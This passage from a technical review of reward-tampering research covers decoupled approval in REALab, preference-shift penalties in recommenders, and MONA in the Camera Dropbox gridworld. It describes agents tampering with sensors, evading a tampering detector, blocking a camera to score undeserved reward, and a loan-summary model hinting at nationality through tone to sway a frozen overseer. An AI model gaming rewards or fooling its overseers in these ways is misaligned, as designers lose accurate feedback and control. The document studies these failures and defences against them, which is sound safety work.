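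Another test nearly isolates the restriction's effect on performance. In a gridworld where the agent moves a box upwards, Opryshko and colleagues changed the layout so that collecting a bonus no longer interfered with the task. The method then accepted every transition and recovered the secure-feedback agent's policy, which suggests that the restriction did not reduce performance in that small world. On the seven main tasks, "comparable" performance could still be modestly lower, because by Lehr's rule ten runs per agent are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

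The method also needs initial data without any reward hacking. For the gridworlds, this data came from versions with the loophole removed. In the main tests, the method generally used the environment's true dynamics to simulate the two copies, and in a world where a bucket made every square look like a watered tomato, it was given a model without that illusion. Each check requires extra training and simulation, although the agent runs one only when a reward differs noticeably from its prediction. Like a TI-considering agent, it could reject a genuine correction if the resulting policy scored lower under its current reward model.

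### An agent that asks its parents

Current-reward agents do not plan for corrections, even predictable ones. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. They call the learning process *uninfluenceable* if what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment. A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by building a *counterfactual* agent, which pursues the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy.

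The test environment is a 4-by-3 gridworld where an agent asks a parent which career to pursue. Money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. A banker earns 10 points for reaching the money, a doctor earns 1 point for reaching the stethoscope, and each move subtracts 0.1 points. Until the agent has asked a parent, it gives each career's reward half weight.

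The influenceable agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it visits first. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so it pursues the career she would name. Armstrong and colleagues treat her answer as correct when they calculate the true return. They trained both agents by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each setup, and these are the values of the policies the agents learned:

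| Parents' answers | Return the influenceable agent expects | Its true return | Counterfactual agent's true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each says either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both always agree, on either career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother says banker and the father says doctor, the counterfactual agent quickly learns to go straight to the money. The influenceable agent first makes a four-move detour to the mother, because it gets full credit for the money only after hearing her answer. The detour lowers its score by 0.4 points, whichever career is correct.

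When both parents would say "doctor", the influenceable agent avoids asking. While it is undecided, it values the money at half of 10 points, so it goes to the money and expects a return of 4.9. Under the correct reward function, it gets nothing for the money and loses 0.1 points for the move.

When the answers are independent, both agents learn slowly. The influenceable agent asks the father because he is closer. When the parents disagree, which happens half the time, the agent pursues the wrong career, and this lowers its true return to 2.45. Asking either parent leads to each career equally often, so a test of average answers would not reveal this influence. Armstrong and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black. Before the flip, the program can arrange to be rewarded for its opponent's victory instead of its own. The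 chance of being rewarded for a white victory is still one half, but the program gains because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

The size of the performance loss again depends on the score used. The counterfactual agent scores 82% below what the influenceable agent expects when both parents say doctor, and 4% below when they answer independently. Its true return is higher than the influenceable agent's in both cases. When the parents always agree, neither agent can influence the answer, so this case serves as a secure-feedback test. The two agents score equally in it, so the restriction does not reduce performance.

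The counterfactual agent does better partly because the mother's answer is treated as correct. If the father's answer were correct instead, the influenceable agent would score 5.2 in the independent case and the counterfactual agent 2.25. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly steer it. Designers therefore have to settle much in advance, including which answer should count.

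### Engagement under a penalty on preference shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* comes closest to measuring this trade-off for a person's tastes. It represents each simulated user's tastes as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users choose more predictably when their tastes point in certain other directions, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting their tastes there.

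The paper scores the items users choose in three ways. *Engagement* is their value according to the user's tastes at the time. The second score uses the user's initial tastes instead, and the third uses the "natural" tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations. The unpenalised recommenders maximised engagement alone, while the penalised ones maximised the sum of all three scores.

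| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Long-term, no penalty, trained on a learned user model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| Long-term, penalty, trained on a learned user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

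For the long-term recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, the penalty reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The recommended items were worth 6.21 by users' initial tastes with the penalty, and about zero without it. The penalised recommender got less engagement than the unpenalised myopic one, so the penalty removed more engagement than long-term planning had added, although the paper calls the loss slight.

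A real company could not safely experiment on its users in this way, so the paper also trained recommenders on a model of users learned from past interactions. In this setting, the penalty reduced engagement from 6.40 to 5.48, or by 14%. The drop is smaller mainly because the unpenalised recommender performed worse when it learned from an imperfect model. The penalised recommender's engagement was still 27% below the best unrestricted recommender's 7.49.

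Using the learned model for evaluation can be even more misleading. For the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, the model estimated engagement at 5.58 without the penalty and 5.42 with it. A designer relying on these estimates would conclude that the tax was 3% when it was 30%. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly on the sum of the three scores, so it was more useful for choosing between them than for measuring the tax.

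Much of the lost engagement would have come from shifting users' tastes, which the penalty was meant to prevent. The experiment did not include users whose tastes cannot change, so it is unclear how much legitimate performance was also lost. The standard errors are below 0.1, but they measure variation across 1,000 simulated trajectories, not between training runs. The experimenters also designed the environment so that a long-term recommender would gain from shifting tastes, and the performance loss may be smaller where shifting them increases engagement less.

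### Why a penalty is different from removing an incentive

A penalty makes a shift in tastes less profitable but can leave it worthwhile. Let $E$ be engagement, and let $E_0$ and $E_n$ be the values of the same items by initial and natural tastes. Subtracting a fraction $\lambda$ of each gap gives

$$E - \lambda(E - E_0) - \lambda(E - E_n) = (1 - 2\lambda)E + \lambda E_0 + \lambda E_n.$$

The equal weights in the experiment correspond to $\lambda = 1/3$, so a third of the objective still rewards engagement produced by changed tastes. If a manipulative plan raised $E$ by 5 points and lowered $E_0$ and $E_n$ by 2 points each, the sum would rise by 1 and the recommender would choose it.

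Setting $\lambda = 1/2$ would remove $E$ from the objective, but the recommender would still have an incentive to control its users' tastes. $E_0$ scores the items that users actually choose, and those choices depend on their current tastes, so the recommender can raise $E_0$ by keeping those tastes close to where they started. The paper warns against a system that tries to keep preferences static. The frozen-state form of a path-specific objective avoids this problem because it also simulates the users' choices with frozen tastes, so neither changing nor preserving their real tastes affects the score.

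The same problem arises for a current-reward agent that treats a person's preferences as its reward function. Those preferences affect what the person does, so they are not private in the sense that Everitt and colleagues' result requires. The result therefore no longer rules out an incentive to influence those preferences.

A penalty discourages accidental shifts in users' tastes as well as those that raise the recommender's reward, but it can also discourage harmless ones. The penalised recommender's items scored 6.21 when judged by users' initial tastes, but 4.57 when judged by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The penalty may have prevented some changes in taste that would have happened anyway.

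### When the change would be welcome

People often want their preferences to change, and an agent that serves their initial preferences can hinder that change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient approves of at the start. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging them even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

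The paper calls this *lock-in*. In another of its examples, a recommender can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob already is one when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to try to revive his interest if he loses it. Updating the preferences regularly may not help, because as long as the system keeps him a believer, he will keep asking for the same material.

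Serving people's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants to be a poet, although he would come to hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write, and he ends up with a life he rates at −10 per time step. According to the paper, this number could be made arbitrarily low, so good performance by initial preferences does not guarantee any level of later satisfaction.

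The paper considers several alternatives, each with its own cost:

- *Follow natural change.* The system scores each outcome by the preferences the person would have had without it. This lets preferences develop, but gives no credit for helping them improve beyond their natural course. It also fails to help Derek, whose ambition would have persisted.
- *Forbid influence.* The system maximises current satisfaction but must leave the natural course of preferences unchanged. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing.
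- *Allow influence that every version of the person prefers to inaction.* A language tutor might pass this test if both the beginner and the later fluent speaker preferred having the lessons. But the two versions of Bob want opposite things, so the system again does nothing.

These small constructed cases prove that failure is possible but don't show how common it is. The loss from freezing preferences probably depends on the service. A news recommender might lose little, while a tutor or therapy chatbot might lose more because it exists largely to change the people who use it. None of the experiments above measures this loss. An experimenter could measure it by simulating users who can acquire a taste they would endorse both before and after acquiring it, then comparing how often the restricted and unrestricted agents help them acquire it.

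## Learning speed and the price of feedback

The decoupled-approval experiments did not compare how quickly the agents learned or how much of an approver's time they would need. A calculation on the two-state problem suggests what would slow learning and how a designer might avoid most of the slowdown. Research on human feedback gives a rough idea of what the approval would cost.

### What the training budgets allow

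Uesato and colleagues trained most of their REALab agents for 8 hours, or roughly 100 million steps across 80 parallel processes. They trained the standard agents for 24 hours. The experimenters chose these training times, so the difference doesn't show that decoupled approval learns three times as fast. Many agents levelled off well before training ended, but the published tables give only final returns. The researchers studied only "behavior in the limit" and warn that their efficiency comparisons may not hold in many practical settings.

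The length of training can change how well a method appears to work. The agent trained against a tampering detector learned to evade it, but later in training than the standard agent learned to tamper. If training had stopped early enough, the detector might have looked like a success. Stopping early could instead make decoupled approval look worse than it is, if noisy updates slow its early learning.

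An experimenter could measure learning speed by counting the steps and queries each agent needs to reach, say, 80% of the secure-feedback agent's final return. Both counts matter because a design that saves steps may use more of the approver's time.

### How much noise the corruption adds

The two-state problem is small enough to show how much noise remains in each update under decoupling. The figures below are calculated from the problem's definition, not measured in experiments.

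In that problem, true approval is 1 for the desirable action and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to the observed score. If the agent chooses each action half the time, each update is half the observed score, with a plus sign for a query about tampering and a minus sign for one about the desirable action. Positive updates favour tampering. Four combinations of action and query are equally likely:

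| Action carried out | Query | Observed score | Update | Update after subtracting 5.5 from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | +5 | +2.25 |
| Tampering | Desirable | 11 | −5.5 | −2.75 |
| Desirable | Tampering | 0 | 0 | −2.75 |
| Desirable | Desirable | 1 | −0.5 | +2.25 |

The average update is $(5 - 5.5 + 0 - 0.5)/4 = -0.25$, as before, and the variance is

$$\frac{25 + 30.25 + 0 + 0.25}{4} - 0.25^2 \approx 13.8.$$

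Without corruption, the update is 0 for a query about tampering and −0.5 for a query about the desirable action. The average is again −0.25, but the variance is only $0.25/2 - 0.25^2 = 0.0625$. Corruption therefore multiplies the variance by 221. For a corruption of size $C$, the factor is $2C^2 + 2C + 1$, which grows roughly as $C^2$.

An agent can average out this noise, but that takes more data. For the average of $n$ updates to be two standard errors away from zero, $n$ has to be four times the variance divided by the square of the mean. The agent therefore needs 4 updates without corruption and 884 with it. A non-decoupled agent needs only about 6 updates to reach the same threshold, but its average update points in the wrong direction.

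### Reducing the noise

Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a *baseline* from the score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the result as a comparison between the outcome and what the agent could have expected from its current state. In the two-state problem, subtracting a constant baseline of 5.5, the average score, gives the last column of the table. The mean update stays at −0.25 and the variance falls to 6.25, which is still nearly half of the noise that corruption causes. Without corruption, the matching baseline of 0.5 removes the variance entirely, because every update becomes −0.25.

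Decoupling permits a better baseline. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged if it is independent of the sampled action, given the situation in which the agent chose it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the baseline therefore can't depend on the next state, because the sampled action affects that state. In decoupled approval, the agent learns about the query, which does not affect the next state, so the baseline can be 10.5 after tampering and 0.5 after the desirable action. All four updates then equal −0.25, so the variance is zero.

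This works only if the agent can predict the corruption from what it observes, but a sensor may fail without visible signs. The policy-gradient agents in REALab predicted their baseline from the situation before the action, so it could account for a block the agent had already moved but not for one it was about to push.

The agent can avoid the need for prediction by drawing two independent queries at once, which the approver scores under the same conditions. Each score then serves as the baseline for the other, a version of the *leave-one-out* baseline that some developers use to train language models. Subtracting one score from the other removes any offset common to both. The update is zero if the queries are the same and −0.5 if they differ. The variance is 0.0625, the same as for a single query without corruption, but the method needs twice as many judgements.

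| Update rule, with both actions equally likely | Average update | Variance | Updates for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | −0.25 | 0.0625 | 4 |
| No corruption, constant baseline | −0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Corruption, not decoupled | +2.25 | 7.6 | 6, towards tampering |
| Corruption, decoupled | −0.25 | 13.8 | 884 |
| Corruption, decoupled, constant baseline | −0.25 | 6.25 | 400 |
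| Corruption, decoupled, baseline from the new state | −0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Corruption, decoupled, two queries | −0.25 | 0.0625 | 4, using 8 queries |

The last two rows assume that corruption shifts every query's score equally, which is not true in REALab. They still suggest that much of the slowdown would come from the choice of baseline, so an experimenter should try a better one before attributing slow learning to decoupling.

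The added variance also shrinks as the agent tampers less. With a constant baseline set to the average score, corruption multiplies the variance by about 7 when the agent tampers on 5% of steps and by about 2 when it tampers on 1%. Most of the extra training would therefore be needed early, while the agent still tampers often.

If feedback is secure, decoupling adds no noise to a policy-gradient update, because the score depends only on the query, which has the same distribution as the action a non-decoupled agent would learn from. In the notation of the four training conditions, a slowdown from this noise is therefore part of the damage that remains under corruptible feedback, not part of the performance lost to the restriction. Running the missing secure condition would test this, since the decoupled and non-decoupled approval agents should have the same learning curve there, apart from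 chance.

### Noise in the Q-learning version

The importance-sampling correction in the Q-learning version adds further noise. It takes larger steps for rarely queried actions, which magnifies both the signal and the noise in their scores.

For example, suppose the algorithm's initial step size is 0.05 and the agent is visiting a state in the two-state problem for the tenth time. It favours the desirable action and queries tampering 5% of the time. The step size is then $0.05/(10 \times 0.05) = 0.1$ for a score given to tampering and about 0.005 for a score given to the desirable action. If the agent happens to tamper on this visit, the score is 9.5 points higher than usual. Those extra points would shift the estimate for tampering by 0.95, almost the entire true difference of one point between the actions, but would shift the estimate for the desirable action by only 0.05.

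The random queries that limit these steps take up the approver's time. They keep every action's query probability at or above the initial step size, so if that size is 0.05, the correction can enlarge a step at most twentyfold. But with four actions, a fifth of all queries would remain random. These queries don't directly lower the agent's return, since it never carries them out. A smaller initial step size would need fewer random queries but would also slow learning. The convergence proof guarantees that the noise eventually averages out but does not show how long this takes.

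### What the approval costs

The 8 hours cover only the decoupled agent's training. REALab's approval came from the secure-feedback agent, so the total compute should also include that agent's training. Anyone who could train such an agent could deploy it instead, so the experiment provides little evidence about the resources approval would require when a designer needs it.

With human approvers, the number of queries would be the main obstacle. The published algorithms query the approver at every step, so 100 million steps would require 100 million judgements. In a 2017 experiment, people who trained an agent in real time gave about 1,000 signals in 15 minutes. At that rate, 100 million judgements would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it impractical to require human feedback in every round.

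The number of queries is an incomplete measure because some judgements take more effort than others. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns robots that work alongside people, also considers the time per query and the cognitive load. It notes that a yes-or-no rating is quick but carries less information, so the robot needs more of them. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns every query a cost, limits the number of queries, and tries to make them when learning has stalled. A comparison of decoupled approval with other designs could set the same kind of limit.

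Decoupling may also make each judgement harder, because the approver has to say how good an action would have been without seeing what it leads to. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this practical difficulty. It may be minor for a neural network. REALab's approver already computed a value for every available action, so scoring an action the agent did not take required no extra work. A person would have to imagine the outcome, and might do so slowly or wrongly.

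### Fifteen minutes of human feedback

Because approval comes at every step, it might still reduce the total training needed. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), in which nine people each trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling by rating its behaviour as it played. A neural network learned to predict the ratings, and the agent took whichever action had the highest predicted rating, so it was myopic in the same sense as an approval agent.

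After 7 minutes, the agents' average score exceeded the trainers', and after 15 minutes it exceeded a professional game tester's. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. Warnell and colleagues cite results in which such methods also failed at Bowling after 50 to 100 million steps.

The 15 minutes do not include the earlier training of the image-processing part of the network on frames from random play, or each trainer's 10-minute practice session. More importantly for decoupled approval, the trainers rated actions that the agent had taken, and they tended to wait 2 to 4 seconds to see how many pins fell before giving a rating. They could not do this for an action the agent never took, so decoupled approval may not match the speed of *Deep TAMER*.

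A larger follow-up found a smaller advantage. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, recruited 50 people with no experience of the tasks and gave each 10 minutes to train an agent. On a modified Bowling game, an improved version of *Deep TAMER* performed about as well as reinforcement learning without any human feedback. In the modified game, one action covered a whole roll and the reward followed immediately, so human ratings were less useful.

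Zhang and colleagues also tested two harder tasks, in which an agent searched a maze for a treasure or for an opponent. Their own method added human ratings to the task reward and optimised the total over a long horizon. It succeeded up to 30 percentage points more often than reinforcement learning alone and up to 50 points more often than the improved *Deep TAMER*. These figures imply that *Deep TAMER*, which is myopic, did worse than reinforcement learning without human help on at least one of the mazes. The methods collected ratings differently, so myopia may not explain the whole gap. The faster, long-horizon method gives up the protection that myopic training offers against tampering.

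### Results from 2025 and 2026

Work on language models gives stronger evidence that dense feedback speeds up learning. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a student model writes an answer and a teacher model grades every token (a short piece of text). The student optimises each grade without considering later ones, and the company found that looking further ahead did not improve performance. The teacher's grades resemble the approval in REALab.

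To compare the two kinds of feedback, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems with ordinary reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 gradient steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and the company estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less computing. But the teacher itself had to be trained with reinforcement learning, so producing the first copy takes more computing in total than reinforcement learning alone. The method saves computing for someone who already has a teacher or uses one teacher to train many copies. Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the training service that it used.

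Later papers report limits to this approach. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, presented in 2026, finds that it works only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher can teach the student something new. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation*, find that the standard updates can have high variance even though the teacher grades every token. Neither result involves corrupted feedback, which would add more noise.

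Researchers have also reduced the amount of feedback that training needs. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on choices between pairs of answers. Their method updates the model as the choices arrive and uses its uncertainty about the preferences to decide which answers to ask about. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000. The paper's figure of a thousandfold saving at a million choices is an extrapolation. A larger language model made all the choices in place of people and also judged the final answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much human time the method would save.

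A decoupled agent could in principle choose its queries in a similar way. The query has to be independent of the action taken, but it doesn't have to come from the agent's own policy. If it came from elsewhere, the policy-gradient update would have to weight each query by how likely the policy was to draw it, which can add the same kind of noise as the correction in Q-learning. An experiment that plots true return against the number of queries could settle whether better queries would save more judgements than the added noise requires.

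## When the approval is noisy or learned

Decoupled approval lost little performance in REALab, but its approver scored actions using the Q-values of an already trained agent. The proofs by Uesato and colleagues likewise assume an approver who knows the environment well enough that always taking the most approved action maximises the agent's true return. A person would sometimes rank actions wrongly, and so would a model trained on that person's judgements. Researchers have varied the quality of approval in experiments with a related method, MONA, mostly in one small gridworld.

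### How MONA works

MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, adds an overseer's forecast of an action's later usefulness, $r^A(s,a)$, to the immediate reward, $r^I(s,a)$. In state $s$, the agent learns to take the action

$$\arg\max_a \left[ r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \right].$$

Under MONA, later rewards never enter the score for an action, so all the agent's foresight has to come from the overseer. Suppose moving a box now lets the agent collect two undeserved points five steps later. Ordinary training credits those points to the move that made them possible. MONA scores the move only on what the overseer forecast at the time, and an overseer who sees no use for the move will give it a low score, even without recognising it as tampering.

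*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. *MONA* distinguishes single-step hacking, where one bad action earns the reward, from multi-step hacking, where earning it takes a combination of two or more actions. Its method removes the incentive only for multi-step hacking, so single-step hacking requires other remedies.

Decoupled approval also trains a myopic agent on a far-sighted judgement, but its approver judges a query drawn separately from the action the agent takes. MONA's overseer judges the action taken, so the agent still benefits from an action that corrupts the approval immediately. In the two-state problem, a MONA agent would learn to tamper, as the non-decoupled agents did.

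MONA also needs more accurate scores than decoupled approval does. Decoupled approval needs scores that rank the actions correctly, but MONA adds the approval to the environment's reward, so the scores must also be the right size. For example, one action might earn 1 point now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and 1.5 points later. An overseer who forecasts later rewards at half their true size would score the second action at 0.75. The agent would take the 1 point and earn half a point less overall, even though the overseer had ranked the two actions' later rewards correctly.

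### Why exact approval hides the loss

With a perfect overseer, a MONA agent gives up nothing. Let $V^*(S')$ be the highest return that any policy could earn from the next state $S'$. If the approval equals the expected value of $V^*(S')$, the agent's total score for an action is

$$r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^*(S') \mid s,a] = Q^*(s,a),$$

which is the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. The myopic agent therefore chooses the best action in every state. As in REALab, an experiment can then find a loss only if training falls short.

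A less capable overseer still guarantees a minimum level of performance. Suppose the overseer scores each action by the value of taking it and then following some policy $\pi$ that the overseer could follow. Taking the best action once and then following $\pi$ is at least as good as following $\pi$ throughout, and repeating this choice at every later step cannot make the result worse. The agent therefore does at least as well as $\pi$, so it falls short of the optimum by no more than the overseer would. This guarantee holds only if the overseer knows the value of $\pi$ accurately and the immediate reward reflects what the designers want.

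Errors in the forecasts weaken the guarantee. If every forecast is within $e$ of the truth, the agent loses at most $2e$ at each step, for the same reason as the agents that check their transitions, and at most $2eT$ over $T$ steps. But if the best action is better than the next best by more than $2e$ in every state, the agent still chooses it and loses nothing. Experimenters can therefore compare the size of an overseer's errors with the gaps between actions to see whether the errors could reduce performance.

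### Camera Dropbox

*MONA* examines approval error in Camera Dropbox, a gridworld adapted from a 2015 toy model by Stuart Armstrong. The 4 by 4 board holds two boxes, and the agent has 50 steps to push a box into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right end of the bottom row monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push the other into the hole undetected and then push in the blocking box too.

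The observed reward is 1 point for each box, minus 0.01 for each step. The true reward also gives 1 point for the first box but deducts 1 for the second. Neither box starts on the edge of the board, so the boxes start on two of the four central squares and the agent on one of the other 14, which allows at most 84 starting positions.

The experimenters built an overseer by calculating the best policy under the true reward and using each state's value under that policy as the approval. Nothing on the board can alter these values, so the agent can corrupt its reward but not its approval. In REALab, by contrast, the approval passed through the blocks.

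*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final behaviour rates from the training data released with the original paper. Both agents used PPO.

| Agent | Episodes with hacking | Intended behaviour | Failure | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 1.91 | 0.08 |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

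The two reward columns follow from the rates, assuming every hacked episode puts both boxes in the hole. They omit the small penalty for each step. MONA's observed reward is 48% lower than the ordinary agent's, but its true reward is within about 0.1% of the maximum.

That tiny gap is weak evidence of how much performance MONA loses in practice, because the approval came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly.

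The original experiment averaged ten runs for each method, and the contrast is far too large to be due to chance. But Heath took the percentages from the released data and did not repeat the full training, so they confirm the original result but are not an independent replication.

### Starting from an agent that already hacks

An agent might avoid hacking only because it never blocks the camera during training. To rule this out, the researchers also started MONA from a policy that always hacked. The agent unlearned the hack and settled on the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch. The researchers ran three trials and published the one with the highest observed return, but report that all three looked similar.

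The agent can unlearn the hack because blocking the camera earns no immediate reward and the overseer rates it below a direct push towards the hole. MONA works in this gridworld by keeping the agent from reaching the position where the camera is blocked and one box is in the hole. It would not discourage the final step from that position in the same way, because pushing in the second box earns 1 point immediately. *MONA* defines exact approval as the value of what comes after the present step, so this approval would not include the 1-point penalty, and a perfectly trained agent would push the box in.

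### Noisy forecasts

The researchers simulated a fallible overseer by adding normally distributed random errors, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\varepsilon$, to the exact values. They also varied the *optimisation horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards the agent takes into account. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and 50 is ordinary reinforcement learning. For these tests they replaced PPO with value iteration, which calculates a policy directly from the rules of the gridworld.

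With exact approval, agents with a horizon of 1 behaved as intended, while long horizons led to hacking despite the same approval. As errors in the approval grew, agents with a horizon of 1 solved the task less consistently, and doing well required a longer horizon. Even with large errors, some horizon still gave strong performance without hacking. *MONA* plots behaviour rather than returns, so readers cannot calculate how many points agents lost at each level of error.

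Small errors probably matter at a horizon of 1 because the difference in reward between moves is often small. A step in the wrong direction usually adds two steps, which loses 0.02 points. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the errors in two forecasts are independent, the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the better of two moves gets the higher forecast only about 56% of the time. A blunder that makes the task impossible loses nearly a full point, so with errors of this size it would almost never get the higher forecast. At $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the largest value in the published comparison with no approval, it would get the higher of two forecasts about 22% of the time.

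Unlike the noise that corrupted feedback adds to decoupled approval, this noise does not average out over many updates. The experimenters added it to the table of values before the agent learned from it, so it acts like the errors of an overseer who overrates the same square on every visit. A myopic agent could shuttle between two overrated squares until its time ran out.

An agent with no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task because it had no guidance until a reward came within range. But it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. One possible reason is that bad forecasts sometimes lead an agent to block the camera by mistake, after which the immediate reward for the second box is enough to make it complete the hack. Poor approval can therefore make an agent less safe as well as less capable.

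### A longer horizon as a remedy

A designer with a poor overseer can lengthen the horizon so that the agent relies more on real rewards. In Camera Dropbox, this works as long as the agent can look far enough ahead to push in one box but not far enough to plan the whole hack. The researchers tested this limit in a version with four partly transparent boxes, where the agent needs one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. The overall pattern was the same on larger boards, which made both the task and the hack longer.

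Outside such a gridworld, the designer does not know how many steps the shortest hack takes. With a weak overseer, the designer must then choose between a short horizon, with which the agent fails at its task, and a longer one, with which it can plan far enough ahead to hack. If the designer chooses the longer horizon, bad approval may lead to more hacking rather than a lower score, so an experiment that reports only hacking or only the score can miss the effect.

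Looking further ahead does not always raise the return. *MONA* gives an example in which an agent that considers one step earns 91 points and an agent that considers two loses 91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce this result. The first path's total is higher after one step, lower after two and much higher after all three.

### Errors that favour the hack

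The random errors in Camera Dropbox were as likely to count against the hack as for it. David Lindner, who helped develop MONA, argued in a podcast interview with Filan (2025) that this much accuracy may be enough. He expects the opening moves of a hack to look odd to an overseer. If they score even slightly worse than honest work, training will favour the honest work even with noisy scores. Filan replied that if the two scored equally, the outcome would depend on which the agent was inclined to try first.

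The problem is more serious if the overseer prefers the hack. Filan raised the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer has to imagine the future and can be wrong about it. An overseer might read the first paragraph of a book that an AI is writing, imagine a bestseller and approve, without realising that the rest will be propaganda. Myopic training would reinforce that paragraph. *MONA* acknowledges that the agent keeps an incentive to influence the approval for its current action. Camera Dropbox cannot test this, because its overseer is a fixed table that the agent cannot persuade.

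If designers try to improve the forecasts by letting the overseer see what happens next, they bring back the incentive that MONA removes. *MONA* lists six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column shows how each applies to Camera Dropbox.

| How the overseer judges an action | When it would approve of blocking the camera |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | If blocking would help them carry out their own plan |
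| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | If they mistakenly see a good reason for it |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | If the forecaster foresees the second point and reports only the score |
| Finishes the episode themselves and reads the score | If they push in both boxes without noticing the blocked camera |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | If the simulated camera has the same weakness |
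| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | Whenever blocking raises the score, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

The fourth row shows how an honest overseer can complete a hack by accident. The overseer keeps pushing boxes into the hole until the episode ends, which normally happens after one box. If the camera is blocked, the episode continues, so the overseer pushes in the second box and the score rises to 2. If the overseer passes that score back as approval, training will favour blocking the camera.

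*MONA* reports a similar failure with a language model that summarised loan applications and then made loan decisions from its own summaries. The designers wanted decisions that ignored nationality, but the reward favoured using it. When approval for a summary was based on a frozen model's decision, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. Myopic training had removed the incentive to help its own later decisions, but the agent was still rewarded for helping the frozen model.

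The researchers expect approval that depends more on outcomes to produce higher observed rewards and weaker safety, but they have not measured the trade-off across all six methods. Anyone comparing overseers should check how each obtained its forecasts, because a higher score may come from a better forecast or from a hack the overseer helped complete.

### A learned overseer

Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the exact table with a learned overseer. He trained two simple classifiers on records of the time, the state and the action taken. One estimates the probability that the episode will end in the intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it will end in hacking. The approval is the first probability minus the second, and the agent learns from it instead of the environment's reward.

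The best of these overseers learned from a dataset of 512 examples, and Heath adjusted its outputs to work better as probabilities. After 1,536 training steps, an agent with a horizon of 1 did not hack at all, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of episodes, and its average true return was −0.363.

An agent that does nothing for 50 steps scores −0.5. The reported return would fit an agent that solved 12% of episodes, taking about 35 steps in those, and ran out of time in the other 88%. Such an agent has had little opportunity to hack. Heath points out that the agent may not have hacked because the overseer was too weak to teach any coherent policy, so the absence of hacking is not strong evidence that learned approval is safe.

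The training was also very short, at 1,536 steps. That is about 31 episodes of 50 steps each, and there were up to 84 possible starting positions. The original PPO runs lasted about a million steps, roughly 650 times as long. Heath does not give the score of an untrained agent, so some or all of the 11.9% could be luck. The longest runs in his study lasted 3,072 steps. Hacking did not become frequent again with any of the learned overseers he tried.

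Most of Heath's results come from a single seed, and 11.9% is the best result from a range of settings, so a fresh run might well score lower. He also changed the network and the way PPO scales its rewards. Heath discloses that language-model agents wrote some of the code and carried out some of the runs, and he suggests that others check this work by rerunning the published commands.

### Separating approval error from short training

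The two agents differed in both their overseer and their training time, so the 88-percentage-point gap between 11.9% and the original 99.9% does not isolate the effect of either.

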